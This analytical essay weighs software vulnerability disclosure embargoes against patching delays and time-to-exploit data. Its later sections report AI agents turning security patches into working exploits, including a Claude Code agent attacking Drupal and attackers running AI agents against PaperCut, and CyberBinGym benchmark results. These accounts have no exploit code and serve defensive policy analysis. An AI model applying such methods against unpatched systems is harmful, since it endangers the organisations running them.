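On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA exploit for it. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers released WannaCry, a worm that used the exploit to spread between computers, encrypt their files and demand payment. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel appointments and turn ambulances away.

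Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, whose owners could have installed the patch at any time in those two months. Others ran systems that Microsoft no longer supported, such as Windows XP, for which it released a public patch only after the attack had begun. With a worm, the last few unpatched computers create more risk than their number suggests, because the worm can enter a network through one of them and attack every other unpatched machine there.

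The best recent figures suggest that 59 days is still not long for a company. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that pools data from police forces, insurers, security firms and others, covers the year to 31 October 2025. Its patching figures are for flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalogue. Attackers are known to use these flaws, so companies have most reason to patch them. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary*, the median time to fully resolve one rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that organisations fully remediated fell from 38% to 26%. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* puts the number of organisations at more than 13,000.

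"Fully" appears to mean that an organisation has dealt with every affected machine, so a company that has patched 990 of its 1,000 computers still counts as unfinished. The 26% therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of machines stay exposed. The 43-day median probably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, since a median over all flaws could hardly be that short when only about a quarter were fully fixed.

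The security firm Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of 9 days from detecting a case to closing it, the same as before. Both medians can be right, because if a company patches most of its computers in the first 9 days and the last one on day 43, its typical computer waits 9 days or less but the whole repair takes 43.

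Qualys also found that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA added a flaw to the catalogue, up from 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of closing soon. Durumeric and colleagues saw the same general pattern after Heartbleed, but in the Qualys data the middle phase of patching was slower and a larger share of cases remained open at the end.

Verizon attributes the worse results to the number of flaws, and its figures fit that explanation. CyberScoop reports that the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch in the latest year, up from 11 the year before. Taking 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 gives about four in both cases. This calculation is crude because it multiplies a median by an overall share, but it suggests that a typical organisation completed about as many repairs as before while facing more flaws. Abbasi likewise reports that companies closed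 more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, while the total number of cases grew by 78%.

He also cites Verizon's researchers, who suggest the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on human judgement, scheduled maintenance and approvals. Abbasi concludes that companies need automated repair, which Qualys sells. The limit may be less fixed than the phrase implies, because the firms that do best in his data start patching flaws likely to be exploited before CISA lists them. Companies patched 30% more cases before the listing than a year earlier, but the share of all cases patched that early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

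Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that all of this data predates the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. If companies can fix only so many flaws a month, the maintainers who now release security patches every few weeks are adding to a backlog that was already growing.

### Which delays a longer embargo could shorten

Companies test patches before installing them because a bad one can stop the business. Dumitraș (2015), who worked on the study with Nappa, describes a conflict between patching quickly, to give attackers less time, and avoiding updates that break other software on the machine. A longer embargo would let vendors test more before release, and customers who trust a vendor's updates may test them less. But customers can't do their own testing until the patch is released, because giving it to thousands of companies in advance would also give attackers access to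 it.

A factory or hospital may be able to restart a system only on certain nights, so its staff need to know when a patch is coming in order to schedule the downtime. A firm release date helps them plan, and so does a regular release day like Microsoft's. It makes no difference to them whether the flaw was kept secret for 30 days or 90 before that date.

The obstacle that the surveyed operators described after Heartbleed was not knowing what machines and software they had. A company can list these at any time, so keeping a flaw secret gives it no extra opportunity to do this. The email experiment suggests that outsiders can help by scanning for exposed machines and writing to their owners, but only after the flaw is public and only for machines that are visible from the internet.

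No embargo would be long enough for abandoned devices. If a camera's manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting the device, the owner can only replace it, disconnect it or put it behind something that blocks the attack.

An embargo can shorten the upstream patch gap more than any other delay, provided that the makers of dependent products learn of the flaw early enough to prepare their updates. Durumeric and colleagues partly blame the slow patching of Heartbleed on the lack of warning to several operating system makers. But for products that take 30 weeks to incorporate a fix, even a 90-day embargo covers less than half of the wait.

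Withholding the details after a patch comes out, as Anthropic still does for 30 days, is a different kind of delay. Its value depends on how many owners will install the patch but haven't yet. After Heartbleed, most of those who were going to patch had done so within three weeks, so withholding details for another month would have protected very few. Companies patch their networks more slowly. On Qualys's curve, about a quarter of all cases were still open at day 28 but not part of the 9% tail, so a second month could still protect their owners if attackers had not already worked out the flaw from the patch.

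## How soon do attackers exploit a flaw after it is disclosed?

Once a patch is out, attackers can usually locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and a published description narrows the search. If the vendor keeps its source code secret, attackers have to compare the compiled programs instead, which takes more skill.

After a flaw is disclosed, attackers still have to write an exploit and find unpatched machines. Time-to-exploit, the time from the release of a patch to the first known attack, is meant to measure how long this takes. It is negative if the attack came before the patch.

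### Attacks before and after disclosure

Zero-day attacks are hard to count because antivirus software usually can't recognise an attack on a flaw that nobody knows about. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraș (2012) looked for past attacks in Symantec's records of programs that customers had downloaded onto 11 million Windows computers since February 2008. Nappa and colleagues later used the same kind of records. Once a flaw became public, Symantec learned to recognise malicious files that used it. The researchers then searched the old records for those files and counted a zero-day attack if a customer had downloaded one before the flaw's disclosure date.

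They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure (the dates in their table average closer to 360), and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the malicious files had reached no more than 102 of the 11 million computers, which suggests that attackers were choosing their targets.

After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The number of different malicious files using each flaw also rose steeply, and Bilge and Dumitraș think other criminals were reusing exploits that had already worked. They also found that, of the flaws malware exploited only after disclosure, 42% were attacked within 30 days.

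The figure of 100,000 is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. They also treated every file from a malware family as an attack on the flaw, although early files in the family may not have exploited it. This matters most for the two flaws with the highest counts, because the researchers linked each of them to several families. They missed 24 of the 31 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years, partly because the download records did not include documents such as PDFs.

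Even so, a rise from a few dozen machines to many thousands is too large for these problems to explain. The rise is a good reason not to publish a flaw before users can protect themselves, since publication gives many more attackers the means to use it. It is weaker evidence about whether to withhold details after a patch, because vendors usually released the patch on or soon after the disclosure date, and the study can't separate the effects of the patch from those of the disclosure.

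The same data also show that secrecy does little to protect people whom attackers have already targeted. These people were exposed for most of a year because no defender knew about the flaw. An embargo would have helped them only by getting the flaw fixed.

Attackers who already have an exploit may use it more as disclosure approaches. Bilge and Dumitraș mention the 2011 attack on the security company RSA, in which the attackers sent their exploit file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. They were apparently trying to use the exploit as much as possible before a patch made it worthless.

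### How an average becomes negative

The best-known figures on time-to-exploit come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* reports that Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and 32 days in 2021 and 2022. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that it then fell to five days in 2023, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025.

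An average of −7 days does not mean that attackers usually have a week's head start. If they exploit three flaws 20 days before the patches come out, and two others 10 and 15 days after, the average is still −7, but users had at least ten days to patch the last two.

The average can also fall because zero-days make up a larger share of exploited flaws, even if attackers get no faster at exploiting patched ones. Zero-days made up 62% of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's sample for 2021 and 2022 and 70% in 2023, according to Information Security Buzz. If zero-day attacks began an average of 10 days before the patch and all other attacks an average of 40 days after it, that increase alone would lower the overall average from nine days to five. Mandiant's analysts thought the share might be growing because defenders had become better at detecting zero-days, which would then account for part of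 the fall. But they also found that attackers were exploiting patched flaws sooner, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

The dates are uncertain because victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* therefore describes the averages as conservative. Bilge and Dumitraș's results suggest how large the error could be. If 70% of exploited flaws were zero-days that attackers had been using for 312 days, the average would be around −200 days. Either people now notice zero-day attacks much sooner than in 2011, or the first known attack often comes long after the actual first attack.

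Mandiant also counts each flaw only once, at its first attack, so a patch can still matter to attackers even when the number is negative. In 2025 at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before there was a patch, and three more started using it afterwards.

AI probably explains little of the fall to −7. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its own findings, Kutscher (2026) writes that the company does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. He says the vast majority of successful break-ins still came from basic human and organisational failures.

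### Most flaws are never known to be exploited

Mandiant's average includes only flaws that attackers have exploited. The 2023 figure is based on 138 flaws, a tiny fraction of those published that year. Even among flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public exploit or demonstration code, 72% had no known attacks.

The security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger list of exploited flaws. It added 495 in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of all flaws published in those six months (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). News reports sometimes overstate this share. AlgeriaTech, for example, reported that attackers exploit 28.3% of all disclosed flaws within 24 hours. That is about twenty times VulnCheck's figure, which isn't limited to the first 24 hours. The writer probably mistook a percentage of exploited flaws for a percentage of all flaws.

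VulnCheck measures the share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day they were published. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that this share rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025. It fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, so the latest data do not show that attackers are exploiting flaws before publication more often.

The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Some of the change came from flaws attacked within the first month. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws first attacked between one and 31 days after publication rose from 9% in 2025 to 15% in the first half of 2026. But in both periods, more than 60% had no known attack until over a month after publication.

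VulnCheck sells this kind of data and has an interest in making exploitation seem urgent. Its latest report mostly plays down the urgency, though, with Garrity concluding that the dangers of AI-assisted discovery have been overhyped relative to the evidence. He uses the official publication date as a stand-in for when defenders learned of a flaw, but he told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that the reality is more complex.

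Rapid7, another security firm that sells such data, uses the date CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue and reports a much shorter median in *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026).

| Firm | What it times | Flaws included | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, per Kutscher | Patch to first known attack | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracks | Mean of −7 days (2025, estimated) |
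| VulnCheck, per Garrity | Publication to first evidence of an attack | Flaws of any age, if the first evidence is new | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Publication to listing by CISA | Newly published severe flaws | Median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 (2025) |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the firms treat old flaws. VulnCheck includes a flaw from 2020 if the first evidence of an attack appeared in 2026, and such cases make the median much longer. Mandiant's 2023 sample covered only flaws disclosed that year, so it left out any that attackers first exploited years after disclosure. Averages for recent years may therefore rise as late attacks are discovered.

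### Exploits written with AI

People often wrote exploits quickly even before language models. Bilge and Dumitraș cite a study by Frei, which found that 94% of the exploits in three public archives were created within 30 days of disclosure. AI could still cut the time from days to minutes and let people without the necessary skills write exploits.

The claim that AI has reduced the job to 30 minutes comes from Himanshu Anand's experiment with React. Anand attacked a test application on his own machine, and his exploit could only make a server stop responding, which is usually much easier than taking control of it. According to The Decoder, he is a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, and his team reached the finals of the DEF CON hacking competition three times in a row. His experiment shows what an expert can do with a language model and a fairly simple flaw, but not how often the same approach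 would fail.

A similar test involved Drupal, a program for running websites. When its developers announced in May 2026 that a critical update was coming, a security team set up Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to watch for the patch. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* reports that the team had a working attack 51 minutes after the patch appeared, and estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. A researcher had to step in once when the agent got stuck. The 51 minutes don't include the team's preparations, but a real attacker could have prepared the same way.

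*CyberBinGym* (2026), a preprint from November, gives a better idea of how reliably AI agents can exploit patched flaws. The researchers gave three agents the patched and unpatched versions of compiled programs and asked them to find the flaw and exploit it. The agents triggered the flaw in 88%, 85% and 64% of the tasks, but triggering a flaw may only crash the program. OpenAI's Codex produced a full exploit in 20% of the tasks, Claude in 6% and the Chinese model Kimi in none.

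The patch helped. On 20 of the tasks, Codex exploited two (10%) without the patched program and five (25%) with it. In some cases the patch revealed a usable mistake, and in others it led the agent to give up on an unpromising one and look elsewhere.

These success rates depended on the researchers leaving out common protections that make memory errors harder to exploit. When they switched the protections on, Codex could exploit only two of the 20 programs it had exploited before, or about 2% of all the tasks, assuming it would still fail on the rest. Agents working from compiled patches are therefore already good at finding flaws, but much less reliable at writing attacks that would work on well-protected software. Open-source projects and web software have a smaller safety margin, because attackers can read the source code and many web flaws don't involve memory errors.

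Published exploit code also makes AI look more capable than it is. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws numbered in 2025 and linked much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or did not work.

Attackers are nevertheless using AI on patches, and some of them succeed. In November 2026 Google reported finding a server with software that compared website programs before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and launched them at unpatched sites. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google's researchers said they had never before seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in through them without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Google thinks AI is more useful to attackers for n-days than for zero-days, because a model has much less to read when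 it starts from a patch.

Network Security Magazine's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents to Build and Run Exploits* reports that Google's main example was PaperCut, a program that manages printers. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), from a newsletter owned by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, uses figures from the security firm GreyNoise to describe an attack on PaperCut. On 31 August, one person set several hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to work on two flaws that had been public for four days. Less than four hours later, the agents broke into a real organisation. The campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools.

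In that case, the operator began four days after disclosure, and the agents then needed only four hours. A school that patched within three days would have been safe from this campaign. The next operator could start on the first day, so it would be unwise to count on such a gap again.

### Is the 90-day window obsolete?

Anand argues that it is, but his 30-minute exploit shows how quickly a patch can be turned into an exploit, and the 90 days come before the patch is released. Attackers who work from patches can't start until there is one to study. If anything, faster exploit writing makes it more important to keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready, since attackers could exploit a flaw published early within an hour, while users still have no patch to install.

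Mandiant's negative averages do concern the period before the patch, but they don't show that attackers are exploiting flaws before embargoes end. Many zero-days are discovered only because someone notices an attack, so no embargo was in place when the attacks began. Judging whether 90 days is too long requires knowing how often attackers use a flaw between its private report and its patch, which none of the three firms' figures measure.

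VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws equal 1.4% of those published in the first half of 2026, so about 35,000 were published. Attackers are known to have used 116 of them, or about one in 300, on or before the day of publication. Even if all 116 had been under embargo, known embargo failures would be rare. However, this count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The 35,000 also include many flaws in obscure software, so the risk must be higher for a serious flaw in a browser or an operating system.

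The better argument against a 90-day embargo is that other people can now find the same flaw easily. When Anand reported a critical flaw in an online store in April 2026, the company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Attackers may not need to search the whole program. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch was public, using only a rumour of roughly what it concerned. If a rumour is enough, an unusual burst of activity by maintainers or advance notice of an update might be enough too. Project Zero's early notices name only the product, so they probably reveal less than the developer's rumour, but Willis's assurance that they don't help attackers is harder to accept than it was in 2025.

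In October 2026, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, leaked before the patch. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that a cloud company saw an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official update. A 30-day deadline would not have prevented that leak, although a shorter embargo leaves less time for one.

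These are reasons to shorten the embargo rather than abandon it, and Anand's own advice is consistent with that. He wants vendors to treat critical flaws as emergencies and researchers to push for shorter deadlines. Both would reduce how long users are exposed to a flaw they can't patch. The right deadline still depends on how quickly vendors can produce a sound fix.

A 30-day delay in publishing details after the patch is much harder to defend, because attackers often no longer need those details for open-source software. *CyberBinGym* suggests that an explanation could still help some attackers with compiled software, where finding the flaw is easier than exploiting it. VulnCheck's counts also show that many attackers don't start within the first month, but by then they will have the explanation anyway. The delay therefore helps only against attackers who would have attacked within those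 30 days and needed the explanation to do it.

Most defenders need more time than they have. CISA now tells US federal agencies to patch some flaws within three days, while the companies in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to finish patching. SC Media's commentary recommends that organisations first make the flaw harder to reach, for example by blocking access to the affected feature, and install the patch once they have tested it. The first step requires knowing which feature is affected and how an attack would work, and a vendor withholds that information when it stays silent after releasing a patch.

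## How much is a short, leaky delay worth?

Keeping a software flaw secret for a few weeks can be worthwhile even if the secret might leak. The value of the delay depends on how long the secret will probably last, what the vendor does in the meantime, and how much harm attackers would do if everyone learned of the flaw today. Economists have built models that weigh these factors against each other, and simple arithmetic shows how much each one matters.

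### Who sets the deadline and who pays

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) treat setting a disclosure deadline as a problem of conflicting interests. A social planner, such as CERT/CC, sets the deadline, T. The vendor then chooses the day, τ, to release a patch. Attackers make no choices in the model. They find the flaw at a random time, so the chance that they have found it grows each day.

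In simplified notation, making the patch costs the vendor C(τ), which is higher if the vendor has to hurry. Attacks cost its customers L(τ, T). The vendor minimises C(τ) + s·L(τ, T), where s is the share of the customers' losses that the vendor bears, for example through lost sales. The planner minimises C(τ) + L(τ, T), because it counts the customers' losses in full.

If the deadline T is zero, every attacker learns of the flaw on the first day and customers have no patch. If T is unlimited, the vendor works slowly because it bears only part of the losses, and attackers have longer to find the flaw. The best deadline is therefore in between, and shorter than the vendor would like. A vendor will sometimes miss it, and the planner accepts the resulting attacks because the deadline gets patches out sooner in general. Arora and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the case where some users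 never install the patch.

Other economists doubt that one deadline can suit every flaw. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) describes a similar model by Hasan Cavusoglu and colleagues, in which the planner should vary the deadline with the difficulty of the patch, the danger of the flaw and the kind of users affected. When a flaw affects several vendors, no deadline in that model guarantees that all of them will release a patch. Ozment also criticizes an early version of Arora, Telang and Xu's work for not weighing the harm of early disclosure against the risk that attackers would find the flaw anyway, a comparison that requires numerical estimates.

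### Counting secret days

Suppose hostile actors discover the flaw at a constant rate of λ per day. The chance that it is still secret after t days is then e^(−λt). Adding this up over a window of T days gives the expected number of secret days, (1 − e^(−λT))/λ.

| Assumed rate of hostile discovery | Secret days in a 14-day window | In a 30-day window | In a 90-day window | Chance of lasting 90 days |
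|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% in a year | 14.0 | 29.9 | 89.4 | 99% |
| 20% in 90 days | 13.8 | 28.9 | 80.7 | 80% |
| 50% in 14 days (hypothetical) | 10.1 | 15.6 | 20.0 | 1% |

The 5.7% is Ablon and Bogart's rate for a stockpile of exploits, and the 20% is the July 2017 estimate by Herr and colleagues for Android. Both measure how often people who disclose flaws find the same ones, so they are only a proxy for how often attackers find them. The 50% is a hypothetical rate for a case in which AI makes rediscovery very fast.

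Even at the invented rediscovery rate, a 14-day embargo keeps the flaw secret for about 10 days on average. But extending the embargo from 30 days to 90 adds only about four secret days, and for most of the other 56 added days, an attacker knows about the flaw while users don't know they are in danger. If the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is 20%, the same extension adds almost 52 secret days. Fast rediscovery is therefore a much stronger argument against long embargoes than against short ones.

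Keeping a flaw secret only helps if the vendor uses the time to fix it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a vendor needs at least 45 days to make a sound patch, meets any deadline of at least 45 days, and takes 180 days if nobody sets a deadline. The table shows the expected number of days on which at least one attacker knows about the flaw and users have no patch.

| Deadline | Patch released | Exposed days at 20% in 90 days | Exposed days at 50% in 14 days (hypothetical) |
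|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 30 days | Day 45 | 16 | 29 |
| 45 days | Day 45 | 2 | 27 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 4 | 41 |
| None | Day 180 | 35 | 160 |

At both rates, the best deadline is the shortest one the vendor can meet. Allowing 60 days instead of 45 adds only about two exposed days at the slower rate, which might be worth it for a better patch, but it adds 14 at the faster rate. Open-ended secrecy is slightly better than immediate publication at the slower rate and more than three times as bad at the faster one.

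This comparison understates the value of secrecy because it counts a day when one attacker knows about the flaw the same as a day when all attackers do. Bilge and Dumitraș found that attacks at least doubled after disclosure and sometimes grew by a factor of thousands. If a secret attacker does a tenth as much damage per day as the public would, the 160 days of secret attacks are equivalent to only 16 days of public ones, and even open-ended secrecy is better than immediate publication. The two policies are equal when the secret attacker does about 28% as much damage per day.

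### Adding the time to install

The count so far ends on the day the patch is released, but machines stay exposed until they install it. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched machines install it every 43 days, the median Verizon reported for companies. Then 38% of machines would be patched after 30 days, 52% after 45 and 77% after 90.

A vendor that withholds technical details for 30 days after the patch could therefore help at most 38% of machines, and only if attackers can't work out the flaw from the patch. If attackers can do that in one day, fewer than 2% of machines will be patched by then. Nappa and colleagues found that a median of at most 14% of machines were patched when an exploit appeared, which corresponds to about day nine on this curve.

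The last machines take much longer to patch than a fixed half-life implies, because slow owners make up a growing share of those still unpatched. With a fixed half-life, only 0.3% of machines would remain unpatched after a year, but Qualys expected no early repair for about 9% of its cases. The curve also overstates how many machines are unpatched in the first weeks, because the 43 days are counted until a company has patched its last affected machine.

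### If few people would find the flaw, why fix it?

Counting the days a flaw stays secret makes a low rate of rediscovery look good. But Eric Rescorla, who studied patching after a 2002 OpenSSL flaw, noted that if nobody else would have found a flaw, publishing a patch reveals it to attackers who would never have known about it.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla compares two choices open to a well-meaning researcher who is first to find a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor releases a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from it, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to install it. He calls the cost of these attacks Cpub. If she keeps quiet, there may be no attacks. But with probability p someone else finds the flaw, and Rescorla makes the worst-case assumption that this person is malicious. The malicious finder and a few associates then use the flaw in secret,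 at a cost of Cpriv, until somebody notices. The vendor then releases a patch, and users suffer Cpub as well.

Reporting the flaw reduces the expected harm only if p × (Cpriv + Cpub) is greater than Cpub, which means the secret attacks must do more than (1 − p)/p times as much damage as the public ones. That threshold is 16.5 times if p is 5.7% and four times if p is 20%. But the relevant p covers the software's whole remaining life, not just one year. Ablon and Bogart's rate for their full 14 years was 40%, which lowers the threshold to 1.5 times.

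Rescorla thought p was probably tiny. He reasoned that if people find F of a program's V flaws during its lifetime, the chance of rediscovering any particular one is at most F/V. As people use up the supply, new discoveries should become rarer. He looked for this decline in 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002, estimating when each had entered the software. He found no significant trend in any of four operating systems. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. A constant rate of discovery would mean an almost endless supply of flaws and a p close to zero.

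Rescorla also considered whether the supply might shrink. Using assumptions that favoured disclosure, the fastest decline he could get from the data had half the flaws coming to light in about two and a half years. Even if someone would eventually find every flaw, he argued, people would rather suffer a loss later than now. If they discount future losses by 3% a year, discovery by an attacker has to cost at least 12% more than a report today for the report to be worthwhile. At a discount rate of 12% a year, it has to cost 52% more. He doubted the difference was that large, because he expected someone to notice widespread secret attacks within about a month, and because most of the damage came later, while users were slowly patching.

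Ablon and Bogart note that similar reasoning might justify a government in keeping flaws secret when its adversaries mostly don't know about them. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker. It likewise concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for zero-days cheaply.

Frequent rediscovery therefore makes a patch more urgent, but the secret may not last until the patch is ready. When rediscovery is rare, the secret lasts long enough for the vendor to make a patch, but there is less reason to make one.

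These two effects don't cancel out, because Rescorla's inequality also depends on how much damage attackers do after the patch. If users install updates so quickly that Cpub is only a quarter of Cpriv, reporting is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 20%. If Cpub is a tenth of Cpriv, the threshold drops to 9%. Rescorla said that automatic updates would make disclosure more attractive and that faster exploit writing would make it less so, and both have happened since.

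He also allowed that a vendor may be able to escape the dilemma by hiding the fix in a routine update, which protects users without alerting attackers as long as attackers can't recover the flaw from the update. Linux developers rely on much the same idea, though language models that can read patches make flaws harder to hide this way.

### Replies to Rescorla

Ozment tested the assumption that rediscovery is negligible, using Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Microsoft sometimes credited more than one finder for a flaw, so he read the finders' reports and wrote to them to check that they had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.69%) had been found independently more than once. He had dates for both reports for five of these, and the second report came from about six days to more than two years after the first.

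This shows that p is not close to zero, but not whether disclosure is worthwhile. If p is 7.69%, secret attacks would still have to do 12 times as much damage as public ones to justify it. Ozment's figure is a minimum, however, because it counts only people who found a flaw before its patch, reported it to Microsoft and received credit. Rescorla's p should include anyone who would find the flaw while people still used the software.

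Other critics thought that people tend to look for bugs in the same places. In a 2004 mailing-list thread with the same title as the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his experience, the bugs he found tended to be ones that others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. Wash (2004) suggested in the same thread that searchers are drawn by a "critical mass of interest". Ozment lists several things that could produce one, including shared tools and the discovery of a new type of mistake. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in image-handling software.

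Later studies also found signs that the supply of flaws does shrink. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed 15 versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They found that 62% of the reported flaws had been there from the start, with strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws became rarer. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became more secure over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

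A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking for flaws. Ozment admitted in 2005 that he could not measure how much effort people had put into searching OpenBSD, and Rescorla had the same problem with his own data. OpenBSD's developers also took pride in hunting for flaws, so software with less careful developers may not improve in the same way.

Rescorla's assumption about secret attacks has held up less well. He relied on an estimate that a flaw known to attackers becomes public within about a month, but the zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitraș found had lasted an average of 312 days. Most of those attacks reached few machines, so the total harm from secret attacks (Cpriv) may still have been small. But a report would have been worth far more to the people targeted than his model implies.

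Rescorla's argument is strongest for an obscure flaw in software that users rarely update. For popular software that updates itself, the case for fixing flaws is much stronger, because attackers have more reason to look for them and less time to use what they learn from a patch. He limited his claim to new examples of known types of mistake and described his data as "in quite bad shape".

### Could defenders run out of flaws to fix?

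AI could change the answer under Rescorla's own formula, which uses F/V, the share of a program's flaws that searchers find. When that share is small, each fix does little good. If AI tools raise it close to one, attackers will probably learn of any flaw that defenders leave alone.

Mozilla expects defenders to gain from this. In a statement quoted by LWN (2026), a Linux news site, it argues that attackers benefit when machines miss flaws that humans can find, because an attacker can spend months looking for a single one. If every flaw is easy to find, defenders can find them too. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, points out that the 271 Firefox flaws Mozilla found with Claude Mythos Preview and then fixed are gone for good.

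But 271 fixes don't show how many flaws remain. In September, Schneier (2026) predicted that the number of flaws found by AI would keep rising and then fall as the supply ran out, but said nobody knew how high the peak would be or how quickly the fall would come. Better models may also keep finding subtler flaws, and programmers keep adding new ones. If the supply does run low, giving defenders a head start prevents some attacks instead of only postponing them, because attackers who get the same tools later will find fewer flaws to use.

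### Where a constant rate misleads

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues studied 25,358 reports of flaws in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 in Firefox. The chance that someone would report an unfixed flaw again was highest in the first few days after the first report and then fell quickly, though some were reported again much later. They conclude that a limited number of flaws are quick and easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

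On the curve fitted to the Chromium data, the chance of rediscovery on day t is proportional to t^(−0.70). About a third of the risk in a 90-day window therefore falls in the first week, and the risk on day 30 is roughly a tenth of the risk on day 1. This makes a flaw that nobody else has reported after a month a better candidate for an extension than a newly reported flaw. But the release of a new AI model could start another cluster of rediscoveries, with little warning for the maintainer.

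Clustering matters less for the total number of secret days. If the chance of discovery in 90 days is 20%, the worst case is that all of that chance falls on the first day. The window would still provide an average of 72 secret days, compared with 80.7 if the discovery rate were constant.

Attackers who stay silent are a bigger problem, because no vendor's records include them. Atefi and colleagues compared reported flaws with those that attackers had exploited. High-severity flaws made up 71% of the exploited flaws in Chromium but only 45% of those that outside researchers reported. In Firefox, outside researchers seldom reported flaws in the component that attackers exploited most often. The comparison rests on just 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, but it suggests that attackers look for different flaws than researchers do. Attackers could therefore find flaws at a higher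 or lower rate than bug reports indicate.

Suppose ten hostile groups are searching for a flaw independently, and each has the 5.7% yearly chance of finding it that Ablon and Bogart measured. There is a 44% chance that at least one group finds the flaw within a year, but a 90-day embargo would still keep it secret for almost 84 days on average. A few hidden competitors therefore do little harm to a short embargo, but they make it very risky to rely on keeping a secret for years.

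An average rediscovery rate also hides differences in harm. In both browsers, people rediscovered critical flaws more often than most other flaws, which Atefi and colleagues attribute partly to the higher rewards for reporting them. Attackers have a similar incentive, since critical flaws are worth more to them too. An embargo policy based on the average rate will therefore tend to keep the most dangerous flaws secret for too long. The harm from discovery also depends on the flaw, since one attacker who secretly knows of a flaw in a hospital's network may do more damage than thousands who know of one that only crashes a browser.

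Finally, the count of secret days is the same whether or not the vendor works on a patch during them. Suppose the vendor that needs 45 days to make a patch leaves the report unread for the first 45. Its users can then expect about nine exposed days instead of two at a leak rate of 20% in 90 days, and 70 instead of 27 at the hypothetical rate of 50% in 14 days.

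## What happened when AI models were held back so that defenders could go first?

Under managed access, a company gives a model only to selected users for a time. OpenAI tried a form of this in 2019 with a model that wrote text, before Anthropic used managed access for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's attempt is easier to judge because defenders respond to software flaws largely by patching them, and outsiders could count at least some of the patches.

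### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages in someone else's name, so it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion. It released two middle-sized versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. OpenAI staggered the releases to give researchers time to study misuse and work on detecting machine-written text.

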